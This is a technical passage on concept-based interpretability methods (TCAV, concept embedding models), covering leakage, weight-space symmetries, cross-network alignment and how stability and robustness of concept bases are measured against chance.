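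The CEM has the same advantage on real data. On CelebA, where two of the eight relevant attributes had no labels, it was more accurate than both bottleneck models and the network without concepts. On the birds, a CEM trained with only 28 of the 112 concepts reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 77.1% using all of them. This saves a lot of labelling. But because removing three quarters of the concepts barely affects accuracy, a list of the remaining concepts probably explains only part of how the model recognises a species.

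*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be benign, but only if the representation keeps the information about the class that the concept labels lack, and the information about each concept stays in the part that a correction changes. The main example is a hybrid bottleneck model, which has one number per concept plus 500 unlabelled numbers. With only 22 bird concepts, it reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well.

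The hybrid model was trained with a penalty for class errors that remained after all concepts were corrected. With this penalty, an average of 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the non-leaking model, compared with 2.0 without it. Two non-leaking models with different seeds matched on 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga sees RandInt as an approximate version of the same penalty, which would explain why CEMs respond to corrections despite their leakage. This explanation would not rule out alignment leakage, which also makes corrections more effective.

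*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts this defence only for leakage about the class, which it treats as potentially useful when concept labels are incomplete. It considers leakage between concepts always undesirable. Such leakage complicates research on relations between concepts. If the "grey wing" vector contains information about tails, its similarity to "grey tail" no longer reflects only how the two concepts are related.

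Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, object that people rarely correct every concept. They trained hybrid models on sets of 50 bird concepts with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, then corrected the concepts one at a time in random order. Correcting all 50 reduced the average loss slightly, but in 91% of the sequences the loss was at some point higher than before any correction. The increases were small, and an additional penalty on harmful steps reduced the share of sequences with such an increase to 51%. They did not test CEMs, but CEMs could have a similar problem, because correcting "grey wing" leaves the vectors of all other concepts unchanged, including any information about the wing in them.

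## Why vectors from two trained networks cannot be compared directly

The cosine similarities so far all compared vectors within one trained network. When Ramaswamy and colleagues found the two "rock" CAVs nearly at right angles, entry 37 of both vectors referred to the same unit. After retraining, unit 37 of the new network has no particular connection to unit 37 of the old one. A low similarity between the old and new "rock" vectors could mean that the network now represents rocks differently, or only that the units of the two networks don't correspond.

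### Swapping and rescaling hidden units

A hidden unit is one entry of a layer's activation, together with the weights that compute it and the weights the next layer applies to it. Suppose a layer has two units and the CAV for "striped" is (0.9, 0.1). Now swap the two units and all their weights. The next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order, so every prediction stays the same, but the CAV is now (0.1, 0.9). Its cosine similarity with the old one is

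$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.18}{0.82} \approx 0.22.$$

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, note that units can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the network's output in every layer that applies the same function to each unit separately. The number of possible orders for a layer of 512 units has more than 1,100 digits, and training does not favour any one of them.

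ReLU units also allow rescaling. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and offset by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and the next layer can cancel this by dividing its weight for that unit by 10. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) shows that swaps and positive rescalings are the only invertible linear changes made before a ReLU or leaky ReLU that the next layer can cancel exactly.

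A rotation, which turns all activations together and mixes the units, is therefore not an exact freedom of a ReLU layer. It comes close to one in the last layer before the outputs. If $h$ is the activation and $W$ holds the output weights, then for any rotation $Q$,

$$(WQ^\top)(Qh) = Wh,$$

so the class scores are the same. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, point out why this freedom is still only approximate in a ResNet-18. Its last activations come from a ReLU and are never negative, whereas a rotated version usually has negative entries that the network could not produce.

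### Which relations survive

Any of these changes can be written as $a' = Aa$, where $a$ is the old activation, $a'$ the new one and $A$ an invertible matrix. A difference of means consists of activations, so it changes in the same way. A separator's normal $w$ multiplies activations, so it has to change in the opposite way for $w \cdot a$ to stay the same:

$$v' = Av, \qquad w' = (A^{-1})^\top w.$$

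The two rules give the same result for swaps and rotations. But when a unit's output grows, its entry in a difference of means grows too, while its entry in a separator's normal shrinks, as in the earlier logistic regression case.

Gradients follow the second rule, which affects TCAV. In the earlier example with five zebra photographs, the difference of means was (4, 3) and the separator's normal was (1, 1). If we multiply the second unit by 10 and the next layer cancels the scaling, photograph 3's gradient changes from (0.6, −0.7) to (0.6, −0.07).

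- The difference of means becomes (4, 30). Before scaling to length 1, photograph 3's sensitivity is 0.6 × 4 − 0.07 × 30 = 0.3, exactly as before. The same holds for the other photographs, and the TCAV score stays at 0.8.
- The separator's normal becomes (1, 0.1). Photograph 3's sensitivity changes from −0.1 to 0.59, and the TCAV score rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Refitting the SVM to the rescaled activations gives a different normal, (3, 10), but again a score of 0.8.

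The network makes the same predictions under each rescaling, so a TCAV score based on a separator depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages extreme rescalings, so the effect is probably milder in real networks than in this example.

Uneven rescaling also changes the similarity between concept vectors. Suppose the vectors for "grey wing" and "grey tail" are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and the first unit becomes 10 times larger. If the vectors are differences of means, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. If they are normals to separating hyperplanes, they become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), with a cosine similarity of −0.98.

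The table shows what happens to each quantity when the concept vectors follow the rules above.

| Change to the layer | Similarity of one concept's old and new vectors | Similarity of two concepts in the same network | TCAV score, difference of means | TCAV score, separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping units | drops below 1 | same | same | same |
| Rotation | drops below 1 | same | same | same |
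| Rescaling all units equally | stays at 1 | same | same | same |
| Rescaling units unequally | drops below 1 | can change | same | can change |

One remedy for unequal scales is to subtract each unit's average and divide by its standard deviation before calculating similarities. In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) prove that the similarities between activations then stay the same when units are swapped or rescaled in any way. However, the similarities no longer stay exactly the same under every rotation.

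### How far retrained networks differ by a rotation

Networks trained from different seeds differ by more than a change of coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by joining the early layers of one small image network to the late layers of another. For most layers, the combined network lost less than about 10% accuracy when the join allowed only swaps and positive rescalings of neurons, the exact symmetries of a ReLU layer. An unrestricted linear map did clearly better, so the networks also differed in ways that these symmetries can't explain.

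A rotation accounts for much of the rest. To find it, researchers run the same inputs through both networks and look for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings the two sets of activations closest together,

$$\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert Z_1 R - Z_2 \rVert,$$

where each row of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ is one input's activation. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. Li and Ni applied it to three ResNet-18 networks that they had trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs with different seeds. Before alignment, the correlation between the same entry in two networks averaged 0.003 over all 512 entries. They fitted the rotation on half of the test images, and on the other half the correlation rose to 0.813. The distances between pairs of images, which don't depend on a rotation, had a correlation of 0.823 without any fitting.

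Comparing these networks directly would have suggested that they had nothing in common, even though they arranged the images in much the same way. But 0.813 still allows for real differences, and an average over all entries is weak evidence about any single concept.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of map. The table gives the average error left after the best fit, as a share of the largest distance between any two activations.

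| Separately trained pair | Swaps and sign flips | Rotation and one common scale | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M (language) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |

For the ResNet-18 pair, allowing rotations nearly halves the error, and allowing any linear map reduces it only a little more. The remaining error is not small, since most activations are much closer together than the two furthest apart. The reported error is probably slightly too low, because Nelson and colleagues fitted and evaluated the maps on the same data, which the networks had also seen in training.

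They also prove that a layer is approximately the same across runs, apart from a rotation, a reflection and a shift, if the runs agree on the outputs and the part of the network after the layer roughly preserves distances. The more that part stretches or squeezes distances, the larger the permitted error. The guarantee is therefore not useful when later layers discard most of the layer's differences between photographs.

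*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes a stronger claim about language models, that the rotation between two seeds looks random. The evidence comes from nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a large set of learned directions, to one copy and applied it to another. It did worse than always guessing the average activation. After a single fitted rotation aligned the two copies' activations, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

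The Pythia-160M results in the table show that a rotation fits better than a reordering. McCann found that the fitted rotation was as far from no rotation at all as a random rotation would be, to within 0.1%. This is weaker evidence, because a random reordering of the 512 units would give almost exactly the same distance.

A rotation can largely align the vectors of two networks even when their designs and training data differ. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, studied CLIP and similar models, which place images and texts in a common space. Fitting one rotation raised the average cosine similarity between two models' vectors for the same image from near 0 to about 0.8–0.9. The same rotation, fitted only on images, also aligned the models' vectors for text. More flexible maps matched the image vectors more closely but aligned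 the text vectors poorly. The text result matters here because the vector for a phrase such as "striped" can serve as a concept vector in these models.

### The extra freedom in a concept embedding model

All CAVs at one layer use the same units, so if retraining swaps or rotates these units, every CAV changes in the same way, and "grey wing" stays as close to "grey tail" as before. In a CEM, only the shared scoring function links the coordinates of different concepts, so one concept's coordinates could change while another's stay the same. The following argument is derived from the model's equations, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues do not report it.

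Suppose the vectors have three entries and the scoring function gives the third a weight of zero. For some photograph, the vectors for "grey wing" and "grey tail" are both (1, 0, 2), so their similarity is 1. Now suppose we reverse the sign of the third entry for "grey tail" only, in both its active and inactive vectors, and the sign of the label-predictor weights for that entry.

- The probability that the tail is grey stays the same, because the scoring function ignores the third entry.
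- The class scores stay the same, because the two sign changes cancel. This also holds after a person corrects the concept, since the active and inactive vectors have both changed.
- The vector for "grey tail" is now (1, 0, −2), and its similarity to "grey wing" is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 + 2 \times (-2)}{5} = -0.6.$$

The two concepts have gone from identical to nearly opposite, but the model's predictions haven't changed. This can happen even when the scoring weights aren't zero. With 16 entries per concept, the scoring function uses one weighted sum of the active vector and one of the inactive vector. A rotation can leave both sums unchanged while freely turning the other 14 dimensions, and each of the 112 bird concepts could have a different rotation.

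The argument assumes that the generators can produce the changed vectors for every photograph. A generator that ended in an unrestricted linear layer could do so exactly. The published generator ends in a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers, so changing the sign of its input doesn't just change the sign of its output. It can still produce the sign change if the entry has the same sign for all photographs. For example, if the leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, multiplying the incoming weights and offset by −100 turns an output of 2 into −2 and 3 into −3. If the sign varies between photographs, no choice of weights works in general.

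For the published CEM, then, the example shows a weak constraint, not an exact symmetry. Two runs with different seeds can still arrange "grey wing" and "grey tail" differently, and experiments are needed to measure how much the similarities change.

### Comparisons that work across networks

The safest quantities to compare are tied to inputs or classes, which are the same for both networks. Concept probabilities and TCAV scores are of this kind, although a separator's TCAV score still depends on the scale of the units. For a CEM, one can also compare how much "grey wing" contributes to each species score, because the sign change above leaves this contribution unchanged. (One should first subtract the average over species, since adding the same number to every class score doesn't affect the prediction.)

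Another approach is to describe each vector by its relations to other vectors in the same network. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) does this for activations, replacing each one with its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs. Applied to concepts, this gives each one a list of its similarities to all the others, or just a list of its nearest neighbours. For CAVs this is reasonable as long as the scales of the units don't differ much between runs. For CEMs, a concept could have different neighbours even in two models that work the same way.

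To compare the directions themselves, one must first map one network's space onto the other's. The map should be fitted to other inputs, not to the concept vectors being compared. Any ten vectors at right angles to each other can be rotated exactly onto any other ten such vectors of the same lengths, so a rotation fitted to ten such concepts would show perfect agreement even if the concept names were shuffled. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting the rotation on 3,000 neutral faces, without emotion labels, before transferring the emotion vectors.

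The inputs used for the fit also need enough variety. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, when two spaces differ exactly by a rotation, one pair per dimension is enough to determine it, provided the pairs are suitably varied. For a 512-dimensional layer, that means at least 512 images. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) adds that the fit is unreliable in directions where the chosen inputs don't vary. A map fitted only on indoor scenes might therefore send a "grey wing" vector in an arbitrary direction.

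In tests on synthetic and real data, *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) finds that successfully mapping one model's activations to another's does not reliably make their concepts consistent. An analyst who wants to know whether the concept "grey wing" stayed the same after retraining still has to check it separately, on images not used to fit the map.

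## How stability and robustness are measured

Cosine similarity is a sensible measure of agreement between CAVs refitted on an unchanged network. For separately trained networks, researchers instead compare each concept's neighbours across the networks. A useless set of vectors can score well on either measure, and the neighbour score expected by chance depends on the number of concepts.

### Repeated fits on one network

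One way to measure a CAV's stability is to refit it $n$ times and average the cosine similarity over all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of the resulting vectors. This average is easier to interpret than the CAV's total variance, which Wenkmann and Garreau use, because it has a fixed scale from −1 to 1. But a fitting method that ignored the activations and returned the same vector every time would score 1.

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, therefore multiply this average, which they call consistency, by a measure of how well the CAVs detect the concept, which they call separability:

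$$\text{stability} = \underbrace{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)}_{\text{consistency}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i F_1(v_i)}_{\text{separability}}$$

The $F_1$ score combines precision $P$, the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of concept images it finds: $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. The test images without the concept show the other concepts in the study, so a "striped" classifier has to tell stripes from dots and zigzags.

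They fitted each CAV 15 times in three image classifiers and three object detectors, using 80 images per concept to fit it and 20 to test it. A convolutional layer computes one number per channel at each image position. They also fitted shorter CAVs by first averaging these numbers over all positions or over all channels. The table shows three results from the deepest layer tested in each network.

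| Network and type of CAV | Consistency | Separability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, averaged over channels | 0.976 | 0.423 | 0.413 |
| EfficientNet-B0, full CAV | 0.638 | 0.979 | 0.625 |
| ResNet50, averaged over positions | 0.869 | 0.960 | 0.834 |

The CAVs in the first row are almost identical, typically 13 degrees apart, but nearly useless as classifiers. If the three concepts have equally many test images, labeling every image positive gives an $F_1$ of 0.5, higher than their 0.423. Averaging over channels keeps where the layer responds but discards which pattern it responds to. In the second row, the classifiers are almost perfect, but their CAVs are typically 50 degrees apart, which accuracy alone would not reveal.

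The product of consistency and separability falls when either one is low, but it doesn't show which. A consistency of 0.9 and a separability of 0.6 give 0.54, as do the same values swapped, so it is better to report both values along with the product. A high product also doesn't rule out a CAV that partly encodes the grass behind the striped animals.

Mikriukov and colleagues recommend averaging over positions by default, with at least 40 to 60 images per concept. Averaging suits concepts whose position doesn't matter, but it would treat "stripes on the left" and "stripes on the right" as the same concept.

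They also checked concept sensitivities by comparing the ordinary gradient with the gradient averaged over 50 slightly noisy copies of the same image. For full CAVs, the sign of the sensitivity differed in 146 of 1,500 cases in the earliest ResNet50 layer tested, and in none in the deepest layer. A TCAV score can look steady while the explanations of individual images change, because sign flips in opposite directions offset each other. The 146 flips went in both directions, so the share of positive sensitivities, pooled over three concepts, changed only from 48.9% to 49.8%.

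### From single vectors to whole concept bases

To compare separately trained models, Raman and colleagues look at which concepts lie close together. Let $B$ and $B'$ be two concept bases for the same $k$ concepts, and let $N_B(j)$ be the $t$ concepts nearest to concept $j$ in $B$. The distance between the bases is

$$\delta(B, B') = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{|N_B(j) \cap N_{B'}(j)|}{t}.$$

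The fraction inside the sum is the neighbour overlap for one concept. The distance is 0 when every concept has the same $t$ neighbours in both bases, and 1 when no concept has any neighbour in common between the two. Because the overlap depends only on distances within each basis, rotating a basis doesn't change it, but rescaling units unequally can.

Raman and colleagues define four metrics from this distance, with $t = 1$ for coloured MNIST and $t = 3$ for the other datasets:

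- **Stability** is the expected value of $1 - \delta(B, B')$ when the two bases come from the same method with different training seeds. In practice one averages over a sample of runs.
- **Robustness** is $1 - \delta(B, B')$ when $B$ comes from the original data and $B'$ from a slightly altered copy. Each concept label flips with a probability of 1%, and every image receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50.
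- **Responsiveness** is $\delta(B, B')$ itself when $B'$ comes from ruined data, in which a fair coin decides every concept label and every pixel is random. Here a large distance is good.
- **Faithfulness** is $1 - \delta(B_s, B)$, where $B_s$ is a reference basis that describes each concept by its association with the classes.

The alteration in the robustness test can be large for a rare concept. Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show a concept. Flipping 1% of the labels removes the concept's label from an average of 0.5 photographs that show it and adds it to 9.5 that don't, so 16% of the photographs now labelled with the concept don't show it. The image noise is also strong if pixel values run from 0 to 255, as they usually do.

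If the seed changes along with the data, a low robustness score may come entirely from the seed. Readers have to compare the robustness score with the stability score to find out.

### What faithfulness is faithful to

In research on explanations, "faithful" usually means that an explanation reflects what the model does. Raman and colleagues use it for agreement with known relations in the dataset. They train a separate VGG16 image network to predict the concepts, so that the reference doesn't favour any of the methods under test, and predict the classes from its output. If $f_l(x)$ is the resulting score for class $l$, the entry for concept $j$ and class $l$ in the reference basis is

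$$s_{jl} = \sum_{x \text{ with } j} f_l(x) - \sum_{x \text{ without } j} f_l(x).$$

Concepts that go with the same species should get similar entries. "White body" and "white head", for instance, both make "pigeon" more likely.

Because the formula subtracts sums rather than averages, the faithfulness score partly rewards a basis for grouping concepts by how common they are. If $S_{jl}$ is the first sum and $T_l$ is the total over all images, then $s_{jl} = 2S_{jl} - T_l$, where $T_l$ is the same for every concept. For a rare concept, $S_{jl}$ is small for every class, so two rare concepts are close together even if one occurs only in gulls and the other only in pigeons. Dividing each sum by its number of images would remove most of this effect.

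### Why 0.6 can be a weak result

Take five concepts with two neighbours each, and suppose that two training runs give these lists:

| Concept | Nearest two, run 1 | Nearest two, run 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey wing | grey tail, white belly | grey tail, white belly | 2 |
| Grey tail | grey wing, white belly | grey wing, yellow head | 1 |
| White belly | grey wing, grey tail | grey wing, yellow neck | 1 |
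| Yellow head | yellow neck, white belly | grey wing, grey tail | 0 |
| Yellow neck | yellow head, white belly | yellow head, white belly | 2 |

The overlaps are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1. Their average, and so the stability for this pair of runs, is 0.6.

That looks respectable until one works out what two unrelated bases would score. Each concept has $k - 1$ possible neighbours. If the second basis has nothing to do with the first, any given neighbour from the first list is in the second list with probability $t/(k-1)$. The first list has $t$ entries, so the expected number of shared neighbours is $t^2/(k-1)$. Dividing by $t$ gives the chance level:

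$$c = \frac{t}{k-1}.$$

With two neighbours and five concepts, $c$ is 2/4 = 0.5. The two runs share six neighbours, and five would be expected by chance. If the five lists were independent, unrelated bases would share six or more about a third of the time.

*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (Weng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measure to images and their captions and proves a slightly stronger version. If both sets of lists stay fixed and only the pairing between their items is shuffled, the average overlap over all shuffles is exactly this value, even if some items appear in far more lists than others. In one test with 50 neighbours among 5,000 items, the formula gives 0.010002, and the average over 256 random shuffles was 0.010004.

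The chance level differs a lot between the datasets that Raman and colleagues use:

| Dataset | Concepts | Neighbours | Chance level | Responsiveness of unrelated bases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| CUB | 112 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| CheXpert | 13 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A stability of 0.25 is about nine times the chance level on the bird photographs and no better than chance on the chest X-rays.

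### Correcting for chance

Raman and colleagues report the overlap without a correction. A simple one, for an overlap $O$, is

$$O_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{O - c}{1 - c},$$

which is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical lists. The example falls from 0.6 to 0.2. An overlap of 0.5 becomes 0.49 on CUB but only 0.33 on CheXpert.

The same rescaling is standard in related fields. *Perplexity-free Parametric t-SNE* (2020) and *AutoManifold* (2026) apply it when testing whether a two-dimensional map of a dataset keeps each point's neighbours. *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) compares sets of selected genes using Kuncheva's index, which is also the observed overlap minus the chance overlap, divided by the largest possible gain over chance.

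A positive corrected score can still arise by chance, especially with few concepts. For the 13 CheXpert concepts, the overlap between unrelated bases has a standard deviation of about 0.06 if the lists are treated as independent. A more reliable check is to shuffle the concept names in one basis many times and count how often the resulting overlap is at least as high as the observed value. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes such shuffling for any similarity score between two networks.

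The correction doesn't make datasets fully comparable either. Three neighbours are the closest 3% of the other concepts when there are 111 of them but the closest quarter when there are 12, so matching them requires much finer agreement in the larger set. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) discusses a similar effect, in which the overlap in neighbours between vision and language models collapses as researchers add inputs unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion.

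### What a high score leaves open

Chance inflates responsiveness more than it inflates the other metrics. Two unrelated bases score 0.97 on CUB, so a method that produces pure noise passes easily. The published responsiveness scores for all methods are 0.97 to 0.99 for CUB and 0.73 to 0.79 for CheXpert, close to the last column of the table above. This is expected, because coin-flip labels contain no relations for a method to recover. The metric is useful for catching a method that ignores its data, but it can't rank methods that use their data.

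Three meaningless bases for the 112 bird concepts show how the metrics work together:

| Concept vectors | Stability | Robustness | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, new in every run | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Random, but fixed by the seed | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| The same in every run | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second row assumes that the seed stays fixed when the data change. Each of these bases gets a perfect or near-perfect score on at least one metric, so none of the three metrics is very informative on its own.

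A method can also be perfectly stable but wrong in a way that the four metrics together would not reveal. Suppose the "grey wing" and "yellow head" columns are swapped in the data file. Every run then learns the same wrong vectors, which persist under small changes to the data and disappear when the data are ruined. Faithfulness doesn't fall, because the reference basis uses the same swapped columns.

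Neighbour overlap can miss a mix-up between two similar concepts, even if it happens in only one run. If "grey wing" and "grey tail" are each other's nearest neighbours and have the same other neighbours, exchanging their vectors leaves both lists unchanged. Weng and colleagues demonstrated this problem with captioned images by giving every image the caption of a similar image. Two people then checked a sample of the new captions. Where both judged the new caption wrong, the median share of correct top matches across 22 models fell from 56% to 2.5%, but the median overlap among 50 neighbours fell only from 0.26 to 0.20. Using fewer neighbours makes the test stricter but doesn't remove the problem.

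Neighbour overlap can also exaggerate a change. When three neighbours are compared, and a concept's third and fourth neighbours have similarities of 0.801 and 0.800, a tiny shift can reverse their order and cut the overlap from 1 to 0.67. Reordering the first three has no effect because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* explains, the overlap depends only on how many neighbours cross the cut-off. Near-ties are likely when concepts are only weakly related, as in dSprites. They are also why it makes sense to use a single neighbour for coloured MNIST, where each digit has one matching colour and the remaining concepts have no natural order.

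### How Raman and colleagues tested the metrics

The first check is a synthetic task with two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either below 1/4 (low) or above 3/4 (high). Both are low in a third of the cases, both are high in another third, and one is low and the other high in the rest. The four concepts are "$x_1$ is low", "$x_1$ is high", "$x_2$ is low" and "$x_2$ is high". A model has to predict whether at least one number is low and whether at least one is high.

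Raman and colleagues compare two linear models. The "correct" one learns its concept weights, while the "random" one uses the raw numbers plus randomly chosen concept weights. Each concept's vector consists of its two weights, one per prediction. The correct model had higher stability. A little noise left the relations between concepts unchanged in both models, but heavy noise changed them only in the correct model.

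The random model thus gives results much like those in the second row of the table of meaningless bases. This confirms that the metrics can detect an extreme failure, but it is weak evidence that they can rank realistic methods, since random weights are bound to differ between seeds. The chance level is also at least 1/3 with only four concepts.

#### The oracle impurity score

The second check compares robustness with leakage, using the oracle impurity score of Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*. One computes this score in three steps:

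1. For every pair of concepts $i$ and $j$, train a small network to predict the label of $j$ from the model's representation of $i$. Record its AUC, the probability that it ranks an input with concept $j$ above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The results form a $k \times k$ table, $\pi$.
2. Do the same with the true label of $i$ in place of its representation. This gives the "oracle" table, $\pi^*$, which shows how well the concepts predict each other anyway.
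3. Subtract one table from the other, square all the differences, add them up, take the square root and multiply by $2/k$:

$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(\pi_{ij} - \pi^*_{ij}\right)^2}.$$

The factor $2/k$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose the true label for "grey wing" predicts "grey tail" with an AUC of 0.7, and vice versa, but the learned vectors reach 0.9. Each vector predicts its own concept with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 1 for the true label. The differences are 0.2, 0.2, −0.05 and −0.05, and the score is 0.29. The score squares the differences, so missing information raises it just as extra information does.

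Raman and colleagues computed the impurity score for concept embedding models and for the label basis, which describes each concept by listing the training images that show it. On most of the four datasets, the more robust method had the lower score. They take this as a sign that their metrics measure something fundamental about the representations.

This support is weak because the comparison involves only two methods on four datasets, and the label basis consists of true labels, so its impurity should be close to zero by construction. These data can't establish whether less leaky concept embedding models are more robust than leakier ones. The published comparison also covers only robustness, not stability, responsiveness or faithfulness.

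Parisini and colleagues computed the impurity score several times for the same trained models. Each computation trains new small networks, which made the score vary so much that it often could not separate models with different amounts of leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that the score indicated no impurity in either shallow or deep models, although they differed greatly in how much their concept predictions depended on irrelevant parts of the image. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses the impurity score, while *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage with Parisini and colleagues' score for class information.

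#### Other settings

Raman and colleagues also varied three settings of their metrics:

- **Distance between vectors.** Euclidean distance and cosine similarity gave fairly similar neighbours, but Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries, gave different ones. The choice between Euclidean and Manhattan distance can't matter for the label basis. Its entries are all 0 or 1, so the Manhattan distance is just the square of the Euclidean one and ranks neighbours identically.
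- **Number of neighbours.** On CUB, the faithfulness of the label basis jumped between one and three neighbours and changed little from three to seven. The chance level rises only from 0.01 to 0.03 between one and three neighbours, too little to explain the jump.
- **Share of flipped labels.** On CUB, the label basis kept a relatively high robustness until 25% or 50% of the labels were wrong. Concept2Vec, which learns concept vectors from how often concepts occur together, already scored low at 10%.

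The checks on neighbour counts and flipped labels used only bases built from the concept labels. They don't show how much the stability scores of TCAV or concept embedding models would change with five neighbours instead of three, or how much of a low robustness score comes from the flipped labels rather than the image noise.

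## The experiment that compared TCAV and concept embedding models

In 2024, Raman and colleagues applied their stability and robustness metrics to TCAV and concept embedding models on coloured MNIST, dSprites, CUB and CheXpert. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, a concept's nearest neighbours changed almost completely between runs with both methods. Results on the other three datasets were more mixed.

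### How they built the four concept bases

To put the two methods in context, Raman and colleagues added two bases that use only the concept labels and not the images.

- **TCAV.** They ran the images through VGG16 and fitted one CAV per concept. The comparison examples came from three other concepts chosen at random, not from the usual random images.
- **CEM.** They trained a CEM for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged each concept's vectors over the training images that show the concept.
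- **Concept2Vec.** This method copies word2vec, which learns word vectors from the company that words keep. A small network learns to predict whether two concepts come from the same image, so concepts that often occur together get similar vectors. Training lasted 25 epochs, and longer training made no significant difference.
- **Label basis.** Each concept's vector records which training images show it, so two concepts are close if their labels agree on most images. Raman and colleagues treat this basis as the ideal.

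The training sets contained 60,000 images for coloured MNIST, 4,796 for CUB and 2,500 each for dSprites and CheXpert. The CheXpert sample is about 1% of the full dataset.

Raman and colleagues mention three seeds only when describing a later test. If they used three here too, each stability score is an average over three pairs of runs. They also don't say whether they retrained VGG16 for every TCAV run, as their definition of stability would require. If they kept it fixed, TCAV's stability scores reflect only variation from fitting the concept vectors and choosing the reference concepts, while the CEM's reflect a complete retraining.

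### The scores, read against chance

The table gives the neighbour overlap for each basis. The ± values are presumably standard deviations across runs.

| Dataset and metric | Chance level | TCAV | CEM | Concept2Vec | Label basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, stability | 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.87 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Coloured MNIST, robustness | 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
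| CUB, stability | 0.03 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| CUB, robustness | 0.03 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.00 |
| dSprites, stability | about 0.17 | 0.56 ± 0.04 | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| dSprites, robustness | about 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.19 ± 0.00 |
| CheXpert, stability | 0.25 | 0.26 ± 0.07 | 0.44 ± 0.07 | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
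| CheXpert, robustness | 0.25 | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.12 | 0.64 ± 0.08 | 0.92 ± 0.00 |

The paper doesn't give the number of concepts for dSprites, so the chance formula can't be used. The overlap in the responsiveness test, which uses ruined data, offers a substitute. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 across the four bases and averaged 0.17.

The label basis involves no training, so a new seed can't change it and its stability is 1.00 everywhere. Its robustness scores are more informative.

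#### Bird photographs

The 112 bird concepts have three neighbours each, or 336 in total, and two unrelated bases would share about nine of them. The CEM's stability score corresponds to about ten shared neighbours and TCAV's to about three, so neither method repeated its neighbours noticeably more often than chance. Training with another seed changed the neighbours about as much as training on ruined data did in the responsiveness test, where the overlap was 0.01 for TCAV and 0.02 for the CEM.

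One possible reason TCAV scored below chance is that a few concepts were close to nearly all the others in each run, and these few changed between runs. In the extreme case, where every concept has the same three neighbours within a run, about 92% of pairs of runs would have no neighbours in common. The average over many runs would still equal the chance level, but three runs could easily include no overlapping pair.

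The bird labels contain clear relations between concepts. The label basis kept 97% of its neighbours after the small change to the data, so near-ties between neighbours can't explain the low scores of the other methods. Concept2Vec, which also depends on a seed, reached a stability of 0.29. However, both bases are built from co-occurrence alone, so their scores don't prove that a network which recognises birds well must place "grey wing" next to "grey tail".

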